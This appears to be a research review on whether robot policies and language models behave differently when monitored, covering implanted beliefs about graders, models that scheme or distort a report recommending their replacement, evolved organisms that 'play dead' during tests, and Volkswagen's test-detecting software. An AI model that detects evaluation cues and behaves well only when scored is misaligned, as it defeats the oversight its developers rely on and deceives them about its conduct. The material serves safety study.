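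A second set of documents, which claimed that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, had the intended effect. The original model did not seem to make this link. After the same kind of training, the model given these documents gave consequence-based answers to ethical questions much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. They tested one model with one kind of reward, and more or better documents might have worked where the first set failed.

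It might therefore be easier to teach the jar-packing arm's backbone that a blue lamp means scoring than to convince it that tests no longer matter. Developers could ask the backbone about its new belief, get the right answer, and still mispredict how the belief will affect later training. Højmark and colleagues measured a belief's immediate effect on behaviour, which is a separate matter.

### How much did the researchers build in?

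Mitrani Hadida and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the implanted traits because they expected them to produce oversight-dependent behaviour, but argue that each trait could plausibly arise in ordinary training. For example, training a model to be helpful might teach it to maximise help, and web text contains many descriptions of monitoring. This makes it possible for the traits to arise together, but doesn't show that it is likely. The choice of traits is less of a concern in the o3 experiment, because the researchers implanted only beliefs about what each authority wants and gave the checkpoints no goal.

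For each setting, the team also chose the wording of user requests that produced the largest share of benign scheming and the least unmonitored compliance before reinforcement learning. They note that they didn't choose it for the size of the flip, and that models trained in one setting also showed a flip in the other two. But all three settings involve much the same conflict, so this transfer is only modest evidence that the behaviour is general.

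Reinforcement learning strengthened one kind of oversight-dependent behaviour, but it did not make the model more inclined to protect itself in a different kind of test. The model had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and a language model checked whether the summary hid or distorted the recommendation. On average across the three settings, this happened in 13% of attempts before reinforcement learning and in roughly 5% to 8% afterwards.

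All of these models are much larger than a robot's backbone. The smallest one that reproduced the result has 27 billion parameters, more than three times the limit for a small robot policy. Højmark and colleagues suspect that larger models form clearer concepts, such as those of graders and users, which would make implanted beliefs about them easier to measure. We can't tell from either team's results whether a backbone with 2 billion parameters could learn the same behaviour.

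### Reinforcement learning for robots

Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, so they have no grader whose preferences they could learn to follow. But more developers are adding reinforcement learning afterwards. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned VLAs on real robots using an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, and the VLAs succeeded in all 30 attempts at every task tested. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that average success on four real-robot tasks rose from 43.4% after imitation to 75.1% after reinforcement learning.

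*Beyond Imitation* (2026) explains that much recent work on larger policies uses simulators because practice on real robots is slow, can be dangerous, and requires someone to reset the scene after each attempt. The gains in simulation can be large. *VLA-Precision* (2026) describes a method, RIPT-VLA, that raised the success rate from 4% to 97% in a test where the policy had very little demonstration data.

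The rewards in this work are mostly about the task. *Explicit Kinematic Guidance from Analytic Concepts for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes a typical one as

r = α · I_success + (1 − α) · Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(s, a)

I_success is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 otherwise. Each φᵢ measures some other feature of the situation s and action a, wᵢ is its weight, and α sets the balance between success and these features. None of these terms depends on whether anyone is watching. For the jar-packing arm, suppose α is 0.8 and the only other feature is gentleness, with a weight of 1. A successful placement with a gentleness of 0.5 receives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and an equally gentle failure receives 0.1.

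The policy usually doesn't receive the reward as an input, so reinforcement learning can make the arm gentler without giving the policy the information that gentleness was scored.

A robot also has less reason to learn about its grader than o3 had. Højmark and colleagues think that tracking the grader is useful to a language model because it helps in many environments. A robot that practises one task for 19 minutes can get its reward by learning the right movements, and a general idea of what graders reward would add little. This might change if developers trained one policy on many tasks with many kinds of reward.

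### What could carry over to a robot

One part of the Kimi experiment applies directly to robots. A robot in reinforcement learning can earn a reward only when something is scoring it, so an arm that is always gentle and an arm that is gentle only when scored would receive the same reward, and training would give developers no way to tell them apart. The second arm would still need a detectable sign of scoring and a reason to stop being gentle without it. The language model in that experiment had a file that stated whether a reviewer was present, and its implanted goal conflicted with the rewarded behaviour. A VLA trained by imitation and then rewarded for success has no obvious equivalent of either.

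The reward can still diverge from the real task when a vision-language model does the scoring. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), such a model used camera images and the instruction to judge a simulated robot's progress on a nut-assembly task. It often reported success too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. Training can produce this behaviour without the policy having any belief about a judge. But the policy is being rewarded for satisfying its grader instead of doing the job, and the language models that Redwood trained became more sensitive to what graders reward after receiving such rewards. Whether the same happens in a robot's backbone is an open question.

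Some robots also keep learning after release. *Beyond Imitation* notes that π*0.6, a policy from Physical Intelligence, learns from experience in deployment and from expert corrections. If such a policy behaved well only during training, it would have to work out which of its working hours were being used for training.

*VLRLA* (2026) describes a robot policy whose input includes its past attempts, the rewards they earned and signals that mark the end of an episode. The policy uses this history to improve while its parameters stay fixed, and it became more successful in simulation and on real robots. Because it receives the rewards directly, it doesn't need to infer from a lamp that something is scoring it. If the rewards stopped after release, that would be a clear sign of a change in oversight.

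If this policy behaved differently when the rewards stopped, that would still be weak evidence of strategy. Its developers designed it to adapt to rewards, so it could become less skilful simply because it had lost them. The rewards also indicate how well an attempt went, but not who will look at the score or what will happen if it is low.

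## Does information inside a robot policy control its actions?

No one has checked which facts about robot testing a small policy holds. But every policy receives an instruction, so researchers can use the instruction to test how much information inside a policy affects what the arm does. *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026) changed the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

The main experiment used LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm puts a grocery item into a basket. During training, each scene always had the same target. The team left the objects and the arm in place but changed the instruction to name a different item, so "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The new item was visible, within reach and present in the training data. The team also ran a similar test on real arms in six scenes.

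In the table, "went for" means that the arm clearly approached an object or tried to handle it.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the named object | Completed the task with it | Went for the old target | Completed the task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Real arm | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
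| Real arm | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

With the original instructions, both policies succeeded on about 98% of the simulated tasks, so in an ordinary test they would have seemed to follow instructions almost perfectly. Two models of another kind, which also learn to predict how a scene will change, went for the old target at least 96% of the time.

### The new instruction does reach the network

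Language had some effect on the policies' actions. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a rusty lamp next to a pillow, cut π0.5's success at the original task from 98.2% to 64.9% and GR00T N1.7's from 98.5% to 52.8%.

The team also used each policy's output layer to turn its intermediate activations into provisional motor commands. Naming another object in the scene changed these commands more than naming something that wasn't there, but less than a random sentence did. This analysis covers one successful run per model and measures how much the commands changed, not whether they moved towards the new target.

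Linear probes gave the most direct evidence that the policies had encoded the new target. The probes identified the named object from the averaged activations of the instruction's tokens with nearly perfect accuracy in both policies, in simulation and on real scenes, before and after fine-tuning. But those tokens spelled out the object's name, so the result shows only that the network had retained the word "milk", not that it had located the milk in the image.

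To see why the word had so little effect, the team examined attention, the mechanism by which each token in the network collects information from other tokens. They added up everything that a source token j contributes to an action token i across the whole network, which gives a vector e_ij, and calculated each source's share:

s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_j′ ‖e_ij′‖

In LIBERO, the instruction's tokens made up 26% to 28% of the total in π0.5 and 19% to 23% in GR00T N1.7. On the real arms, their shares were 9.7% and 13.5%. The team calls this contribution weak, but a quarter is not obviously too little, because the instruction makes up only about 4% of the language model's tokens in π0, a close relative of π0.5. The share also does not show what the information is about.

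In one example, the team changed the target from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but π0.5's attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce. They also found that π0.5's activations for the same target were similar across scenes before fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning reorganised those in the middle layers so that they were grouped mainly by scene. The team acknowledges that these findings don't establish what caused the arm to choose the wrong object.

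### A longer way for a fact about training

A fact about robot testing left over from web text would probably affect a policy's actions less than an instruction does. The instruction is in the input every time the model runs, the policy was trained on many like it, and it names an object the arm can already pick up. None of this is true of the leftover fact. Even when the instruction names the milk, GR00T N1.7 goes to it in only 1.3% of trials, so a fact about testing seems unlikely to have much effect on how the same policy moves.

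This argument has a weak point, however, because the new instruction in these trials competed with a strong habit. Training had taught the policy to pick up one particular item in each scene. A belief about scoring might face less competition. If the demonstrations for the jar-packing arm show jars set down at many different speeds, the belief has no strong habit to overcome, and even a slight influence might slow the arm down.

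### How the training data creates the gap

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, trace the problem mainly to data in which the scene predicts the task. They describe a policy's choice of action a, given an observation o and an instruction ℓ, as

P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) × P(ℓ | a, o)

The probability a policy gives an action depends on how likely the action is from the image alone and how well it fits the instruction. If every training example of a scene involves the same task, the policy learns to favour that task so strongly from the image that the instruction makes little difference.

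They tested this by removing the instruction altogether. The table compares LIBERO-Object with LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks take place in the same scene.

| Policy | Object, with instruction | Object, without | Goal, with instruction | Goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 56.6% | 98.0% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 98.8% | 26.8% | 95.8% | 3.4% |

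OpenVLA-OFT does as well on LIBERO-Object without an instruction as with one. On LIBERO-Goal, the image cannot show which of the ten tasks to do, and without an instruction the policies do no better than if they picked a task at random. With an instruction, they succeed at least 95% of the time. Instructions therefore determine the actions of the same kinds of policy when the training data made them necessary.

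In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy trained to pick up a bottle of salad dressing still did so when its instruction was "xxx". When the testers took the bottle away, the policy reached for the usual place and grasped at the air. Fang and colleagues weakened the habit by removing the usual target from some scenes and asking for another object. Averaged over three policies, the gripper then touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%.

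More varied demonstrations might therefore close much of the gap, but they might not teach a policy what the words mean. *Encoded but Not in Control* reports that π0.5 still succeeded 81.5% of the time when the object names in LIBERO-Goal's instructions were replaced with random nouns. The policy may have learned to tell the ten instructions apart by their remaining words. To prevent this, developers would need to pair many scenes with many requests, so that no single phrase or layout identifies the task.

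Because the scene strongly influences what a policy does, a visible sign of oversight could also affect it more easily than a written fact could. Mimic, the imagined arm that slows down under the inspection lamp because its demonstrators did, could acquire that habit the same way these policies learned to pick up the ketchup in the ketchup scene.

### Blocking the routes from words to movement

Attention shares and probes don't show whether a policy uses the information it encodes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* by blocking parts of the network. They first recorded where the gripper closed when they asked for a different object in a familiar scene. SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT both moved the gripper to where the scene's usual target stood. OpenVLA-OFT is much larger than SmolVLA, so greater size alone doesn't prevent this failure.

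π0 and, in most trials, π0.5 made a different mistake. They went to the place where the newly requested object had stood during training, even though it was now somewhere else. For these policies, the instruction did change where the arm went, but it selected a remembered place.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that π0.5 went for the old target in 86.5% of trials. In similar tests on LIBERO-Object scenes, Fang and colleagues also found that π0.5 touched the old target 68.8% of the time. One possible explanation is that objects in different scenes share the same few positions. An arm heading for the milk's usual place might then find the ketchup there, and a tester would record a reach for the old target. None of these teams tested this explanation, and they may also have used differently trained copies of π0.5. All three agree that the policy usually fails to reach the object it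 was asked for.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped the positions of objects but kept the original instruction. In π0.5, the instruction can influence movement by two routes. Information from it can pass to the image tokens, where the object's name helps to pick out the object in the picture, and then to the action tokens. It can also pass directly to the action tokens. They blocked one route at a time and counted how often the arm reached the named object in its new position.

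| Change to π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Image tokens cannot read the instruction | 0 |
| Action tokens cannot read the instruction | 64 |

Blocking the route through the image removed every success, so that route was already helping the arm find the object. The direct route hindered this by drawing the arm back to the remembered place. In π0, blocking either route produced no successes, which suggests that the policy had little usable information about the object's new position.

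The finding also adds to the example of the two sauces. In π0.5, attention from an object's name followed the object when it moved. Across nine objects, this attention was 6.4 times as strong at the object's location as the image average. The policy could often locate the object and still reach for the wrong place.

Zhang and colleagues used this result to correct the policy while it was running. Each flow-matching step follows a predicted velocity v. They measured how much each route changes v and adjusted it:

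ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

Here v_g is the effect of the route through the image, and v_d is the effect of the direct route. a sets how much to strengthen the image effect, and b sets how much of the direct effect to remove. The experiments used b = 1, which removes the direct effect completely. On a larger set of tasks with moved objects, the arm reached the requested object 52.6% of the time, up from 22.0%, and completed the task 40.8% of the time, up from 16.6%.

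Fang and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler correction, which compares the policy's actions with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference. With this correction, π0.5 touched the requested object 40.5% of the time, up from 30.8%. Removing the whole instruction affects both routes, so this method can also strengthen the policy's tendency to move towards a remembered place.

Neither correction retrained π0.5 or gave it new facts. A change in how developers run the policy can therefore give much more influence to information that had little effect on the arm. If a backbone did hold facts about testing, a robot's failure to act on them today would be weak evidence that a later version wouldn't.

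### Language models that don't act on what they work out

Language models that don't control a robot show a similar gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2, a model with 27 billion parameters, a set of buttons that produced different random rewards. They asked it to use a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average reward, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried. The model had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and then press the button with the highest score.

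The model identified the right button in its written calculations 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them, it pressed the best button it had already tried, which the researchers call the greedy choice. The correct answer was in the text the model wrote just before it acted, so forgetting it cannot explain the mistake.

Schmied and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the model's own written reasoning narrows this gap. In their main measurements, the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters earned more after this training, and the smaller one also tried more of the buttons. When the 2-billion-parameter model was instead trained to imitate 32,000 example runs of the algorithm, it did about as well as the algorithm itself, even when the examples contained no written reasoning. Demonstrations can evidently produce the right behaviour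 without any stated knowledge of why it is right, and most robot policies learn this way.

A medical study appears to show an even larger gap in Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the model 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points.

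Subtracting one of these figures from the other is misleading. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold for raising an alarm. The model's 45.1% depends on a threshold, because the model has to decide whether each case is serious enough to mention. Suppose a probe scored every hazard at 0.4 and every harmless case at 0.3. Its AUROC would be 100%, but with an alarm threshold of 0.5 it would report no hazards. For a fairer comparison, the researchers could set the probe's threshold so that it raises as many false alarms as the model did, 40 in 256 harmless cases, and count the hazards it catches.

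There are two other reasons to think the gap is smaller. A keyword search marked the model's answers, but it missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved search raised the share of hazards flagged to 72.9%. The probe may also have relied partly on writing style. Doctors wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the real patient messages in the other half. A classifier that recognised only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 83%. The model still missed 39 of the 144 hazards under the improved search, so some gap remains.

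### Writing narrows the gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured the gap before and after a model reasoned in writing. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, which had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid described in text. Probes estimated where the model took itself to be and whether it had the key. From the model's choices, the researchers also inferred how much it valued each position. They defined the belief-action gap as

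R = max_a′ E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

Here a is the move the model made, g is the inferred value of the position a move leads to, and E averages over the positions where the model might believe it is. If moving up is worth 1.2 on average and the model moves left, which is worth 0.7, the gap is 0.5.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. Its decoded beliefs became less precise during the reasoning, so a clearer picture of the grid doesn't explain the improvement. The inferred values are a weak point of the method, because on positions kept out of the fitting they predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

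Their experiments with the text itself give stronger evidence. When they combined the description of one situation with reasoning written for another, the model gave an average probability of about 60% to 67% to the move that fitted that reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original move. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-choice move changed the model's choice in most cases, while adding a neutral sentence changed it only 9.6% of the time.

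A policy that maps images directly to motor commands doesn't write out its reasoning. A robot that wrote out its reasoning might act more consistently on the information it had encoded, including any information about being tested, but writing may be too slow for controlling a moving arm.

### From a successful probe to evidence of use

Researchers train a probe on activations labeled with the correct answers, so it can learn any pattern that predicts those answers. The network itself may not use that pattern. Similarly, a radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child doesn't use that information to pick things up.

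To show that a policy uses some information, a researcher has to change the information and see whether the action changes. Zhang and colleagues did this by blocking a route. Another method is to copy activations from one run into another. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work on π0.5 in which copying image-token activations from a run with a different instruction could send the arm to that run's target. A third method is to add a steering vector, a direction associated with some choice, to the activations.

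These methods need controls, because almost any disturbance can change what a model does. Basu and colleagues edited medical concepts inside a second model, Steerling-8B. Suppressing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, but suppressing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, a steering direction for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same strength.

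A model may use information even when editing that information doesn't change its decisions. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features in Qwen's activations that were associated with hazards, but setting the 20 strongest to the levels typical of correctly flagged hazards changed none of the model's hazard decisions. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A test can also miss an effect because of how the scene is arranged. With every object in its usual place, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials after researchers blocked its direct route to the instruction. The route's effect appeared only when they moved the objects and the two routes favoured different places.

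For the jar-packing arm, developers could begin with a probe that detects when the session is being scored, then copy the activations it reads from a run with the lamp on into a run with the lamp off. If the arm slowed down, but did not slow down when they copied unrelated activations of similar strength, something in the probed activations must affect its speed. That could be the brightness of the image, because the copied activations would probably carry information about the light as well as any belief about scoring. Measuring belief sensitivity would help to separate the effect of the light from the effect of such a belief.

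## Can a policy behave differently when watched without knowing anything about training?

Mimic, the imagined arm that copied its demonstrators, slows down under the inspection lamp even though it has no information about testing. Selection has produced a similar difference in behavior in programs far simpler than a robot policy, and engineers have also programmed one by hand.

### Digital organisms that stopped copying themselves

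Avida is research software in which short computer programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves, mutate and compete. The software feeds them numbers, and an organism that performs certain operations on those numbers runs faster and so makes more copies. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations. To separate this from the benefit of running faster, he tried to stop them from getting any faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes what happened.

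Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and run the mutant alone in a test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population. Replication rates held steady at first, as he expected, but then began to rise. He eventually noticed that the test environment supplied the same numbers every time. The surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers, and copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

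He then drew the numbers in the test environment from the same random distribution as those in the ordinary one, so that they no longer indicated a test. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that made them replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

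Mutation produced variants blindly, and the system deleted those that were faster everywhere. A variant that was usually faster but halted on one particular set of numbers survived and left more descendants. It only had to respond to its input and did not need to represent a test. In Discover (2005), Ofria joked that the organisms said "Let's play dead", but nothing in his account suggests that they contained any information about a tester or deletion.

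Both versions of the story come from Ofria, and neither gives replication rates or the code that evolved, so we don't know exactly how the organisms detected the numbers. The organisms were certainly small. The shortest program Ofria could write for one of Avida's harder operations, comparing two numbers bit by bit, has 19 lines.

### Getting through half the time

Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a speed-up task half the time. More generally, suppose it performs the task with probability p, whether or not it is in the test. It survives the test with probability 1 − p, and afterwards it gets the extra speed on a share p of occasions. The average gain per new mutant is then proportional to

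G = p(1 − p)

An organism that always performs the task (p = 1) never survives the test, while one that never performs it (p = 0) always survives but gains nothing. At p = 0.5, about 50 of every 100 mutants survive and then perform the task half the time, so G is 0.25, its highest possible value. This is a simplification of Avida, where the system tested organisms only when they mutated, so exact copies of the survivors faced no further test and could spread.

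Such an organism has an oversight flip of zero, because it performs the task as often in the test as outside it. But anyone who looked only at the survivors would see a flip, because none of them performed the task during the test and all perform it half the time afterwards.

Robot testing could produce the same illusion. Suppose an arm has a 50% chance of being rough with its jars in any session, and the developers release every copy that was gentle in a single trial session. The released arms would all have perfect records but still be rough half the time at work. Longer testing would expose them, since such an arm would be gentle in all of ten sessions only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). Longer testing would not have exposed Ofria's earlier organisms, which halted whenever they received the test numbers, so he had to change the numbers to catch them.

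### When engineers supply the knowledge

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software turned on full emissions controls only during official tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reverse-engineered the engine software to find out how it detected a test.

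Regulators test cars on rollers, which let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a published speed profile, so anyone can calculate how far it should have travelled at each moment. One US profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Volkswagen's software measured the time t since the car had first passed a set speed, and the distance d it had travelled. For each stored profile k, it checked whether

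L_k(t) ≤ d ≤ U_k(t)

where L_k and U_k are the lower and upper limits for that profile. If the car ever went outside the limits, the software ruled that profile out for the rest of the drive. Once it had ruled out every profile, it switched to normal driving mode. Some later profiles had looser limits and an extra check, which ruled them out if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second. A car on rollers has no corners to turn. The EPA's violation notice, which Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes, also lists air pressure among the inputs.

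The software assumed that a test was under way until it could rule one out. As Contag and colleagues point out, such detection can be quite inaccurate as long as it never mistakes a test for ordinary driving. A car that runs cleanly on an ordinary trip loses a little performance, but one that runs dirty during a test fails it. General Motors used a much cruder sign. In the early 1990s, its Cadillac software assumed that no test was under way whenever the air conditioning was on, because testers kept it off at the time.

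Only people understood the regulators and test procedures. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which makes the engine computer, wrote the code and that Volkswagen enabled it. The number of stored profiles grew over the years from none to seven and then to ten. The software only compared measurements with stored limits, which takes far less computation than one call to SmolVLA. Security research has shown that small VLAs can also behave differently when a particular cue is present while performing normally otherwise.

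### What separates a robot's test from its work

Many robot tests take place in simulation, where the images themselves are a cue. *PolaRiS* (2025), which tests policies in simulated copies of real scenes, points to small differences from the real scenes, such as slightly altered lighting and missing shadows between objects. Training policies further on a few hundred simulated episodes made simulated results match real ones much better. Without this training, a policy might do worse in simulation just because the images are unfamiliar.

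Policies can also learn to use the difference between simulation and the real world. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies to push a T-shaped block to a target position. The policies received two camera images and the position of the pushing tool but no text, so they could not have read about robot testing. People recorded the real demonstrations and a planning program generated the simulated ones, and the movements in the two sets differed noticeably.

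The best policies moved more like the real demonstrations in real scenes and more like the simulated ones in simulation. Probes on the final activations of four policies identified the setting with 74% to 93% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Wei and colleagues then used two simulated environments to test whether this information was useful. When the environments had different physics, making them look alike lowered the success rate, and adding a label that named the environment restored it. When the physics was the same, making them look alike raised the success rate. A visible difference therefore helped only when the robot needed to move differently in the two environments.

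Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, found much the same on three harder tasks, such as hanging up a mug. A small two-layer classifier could tell simulation from reality in the policies' features with about 100% accuracy. They also derived why imitation learning would preserve this information. The ideal policy's prediction is a weighted average of what the real and the simulated demonstrations suggest, and the weight on the real ones is

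ŵ = w·p_real / (w·p_real + (1 − w)·p_sim)

Here w is the weight of real data in training, and p_real and p_sim measure how well the current observation and a candidate action match the real and simulated examples. Suppose w is 0.1. If p_real is 0.9 and p_sim is 0.01, the real demonstrations get about 91% of the weight. If the policy can't tell the two settings apart and both values are 0.9, they get only 10%.

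Neither team studied oversight, but developers who test such a policy in a simulator and deploy it in the real world would see it behave differently under test, for reasons unrelated to being scored. Wei and colleagues even recommend giving policies an explicit environment label, which would indicate at every step whether the policy was in a simulator.

On a physical test bench, the cue might be a clamp, a calibration pattern or a camera stand that never appears in a customer's building. A person nearby is a less reliable sign of a test, because homes and factories contain people who aren't testing anything. Most VLAs would also need the cue to be visible in the current image, since they have no memory and can't compare distance and time as Volkswagen's software did.

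### When training would select for a flip

A visible cue affects behaviour only if training connects the two. In imitation learning, the connection comes from the demonstrators, as it did for Mimic. In reinforcement learning, it depends on what earns a reward with and without the cue.

Suppose the jar-packing arm earns 1 for gentle placement under the lamp and 0 for rough placement. The table uses invented numbers to compare the average reward for three ways of behaving under three kinds of training. In the second and third rows, the lamp is on in half of the sessions. In the third row, when the lamp is off, rough but fast work earns 1 and gentle work earns 0.8.

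| Training | Always gentle | Gentle only under the lamp | Always rough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp always on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Roughness penalised with the lamp on and off | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Roughness penalised with the lamp on, speed rewarded with it off | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the arm trains only under the lamp, the reward neither favours nor discourages different behaviour with the lamp off, as with the language model that was rewarded only in monitored sessions. Its behaviour with the lamp off depends on how far its training carries over. Lei and colleagues' analysis suggests that if a policy represents two kinds of scene very differently, data from one has little effect on its actions in the other. An arm that learned rough handling from its demonstrators could then become gentle under the lamp and stay rough with it off, although nothing had rewarded the difference. Their analysis concerns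 imitation learning, so this is only a plausible extension of it.

Penalising roughness in both conditions, lit and unlit, discourages the arm from behaving differently between them. This protects only against the cues that developers varied. If every training session took place at the same bench, the arm could still behave differently in a customer's kitchen.

The third kind of training is closest to Ofria's first setup, in which organisms gained from speed everywhere except in the test. A company could accidentally create these conditions if it kept training its arms on the job, rewarded them for the number of jars packed per hour, and checked for roughness only under the lamp. The policy with the highest reward would then respond to the lamp, and a small network could learn to do that without any concept of an inspection.

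### When the cue changes

A change in behaviour that depends on a cue fails when a test lacks that cue. After Ofria randomised the numbers, halting on the old ones no longer protected an organism. No single organism could work out a replacement, and the population acquired one only through more mutation and deletion. Volkswagen's software had the same weakness. A car on an ordinary road soon deviates from every stored profile, so the software would reduce the emissions controls even if someone had attached measuring equipment to the exhaust. Contag and colleagues report that European authorities began investigating Fiat Chrysler after road tests showed much higher emissions than the official tests had.

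A system that reasons about oversight can cope when information about monitoring reaches it in a new form, as the Kimi model did in two of its three settings.

Some cues are broad enough to apply across different tests. A policy that responds to rendered images in general might behave the same way in a simulator it has never encountered. Lei and colleagues' near-perfect classifier doesn't show whether this would happen, because it may rely on details peculiar to the one simulator and one set of real scenes it was separating.

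A robot policy's small size therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave at work as it did under test. Size matters more to how it responds when the test changes. If the developers replaced the lamp with a hidden camera and announced this in documents used to train both arms' backbones, Mimic would be as quick in scored sessions as in any others. Performer might begin to handle every jar gently, because any session could now be a test. Before replacing the lamp, the developers could tell the two arms apart by changing only what the arms believed about it.

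## What does on-robot latency limit?

Latency is the time a model takes to turn a camera image into the next chunk of actions. Robots need it to be short because people and objects keep moving while the model computes. A backbone stores the facts it learned from web text in its parameters, which are fixed before deployment. A tighter latency limit therefore doesn't remove any of those facts.

Latency could still matter indirectly. It might force developers to choose a smaller model, which would hold fewer facts. It might also leave the policy no time to reason between receiving an image and acting, so it couldn't work out what its facts imply.

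### Does a deadline force a smaller model?

A model's size is a poor guide to its speed. Xu and colleagues ran 18 models, one of them with two action heads, on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor and an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. One call took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds on the Jetson, and from 114 milliseconds to 17.9 seconds on the AMD computer. Log parameter count explained only 9% of the variance in log latency on the Jetson and 15% on the AMD computer.

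The table gives some of the Jetson results. LIBERO's simulator carries out 20 actions a second, so a model keeps up only if it needs less than 50 milliseconds per action. Ten of the 19 configurations were that fast.

| Model | Parameters | How it generates actions | One call | Actions per chunk | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | flow matching | 191 ms | 50 | 4 ms |
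| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | flow matching | 119 ms | 16 | 7 ms |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | flow matching | 405 ms | 50 | 8 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 billion | parallel pass | 250 ms | 8 | 31 ms |
| π0-FAST | 3.5 billion | token by token | 989 ms | 10 | 99 ms |
| DeepThinkVLA | 2.9 billion | written reasoning first | 2,396 ms | 10 | 240 ms |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | token by token | 6,293 ms | 8 | 787 ms |

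GR00T N1.7 has seven times as many parameters as SmolVLA and still finishes a call sooner. VLA-0 is only slightly larger than GR00T N1.7 but takes 53 times as long. Most of these differences come from generating the actions, which takes a time of roughly

T₄ ≈ N · t

Latency is roughly the number of steps that have to run one after another multiplied by the time per step. A flow-matching head runs once for each denoising step, a parallel head runs once in total, and a token-by-token model runs once for each token. SmolVLA's ten steps of 14.5 milliseconds take about 145 milliseconds. VLA-0 writes its actions as decimal numbers, which takes 208 tokens at about 30 milliseconds each, or about 6.2 seconds.

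Software overhead also hides some of the effect of model size on latency. In the original runs, a denoising step took 14.5 milliseconds in SmolVLA and 14.7 in π0.5, although π0.5 is nine times larger. When Xu and colleagues compiled both models, which combines small operations into a more efficient program, the step time fell to 2.7 milliseconds in SmolVLA and 6.5 in π0.5.

*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* predicts that size has a much stronger effect. It calculates latency from a model's design and a computer's specifications, assuming perfectly efficient software. A carefully optimised version of π0 on a consumer graphics card reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. For the Jetson, the paper predicts 19.0 calls a second for π0 (2.7 billion parameters), 3.9 for a hypothetical version with 9.1 billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 16.7 billion.

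The two results are compatible. Every version of π0 in the calculation uses ten denoising steps, so N stays the same and only t grows. The benchmark compares different designs, in which N ranges from 1 to over 200 while size varies only about 18-fold. Scaling up one design therefore raises latency, but a developer who wants a faster robot can often gain more by changing how the model generates actions than by shrinking it.

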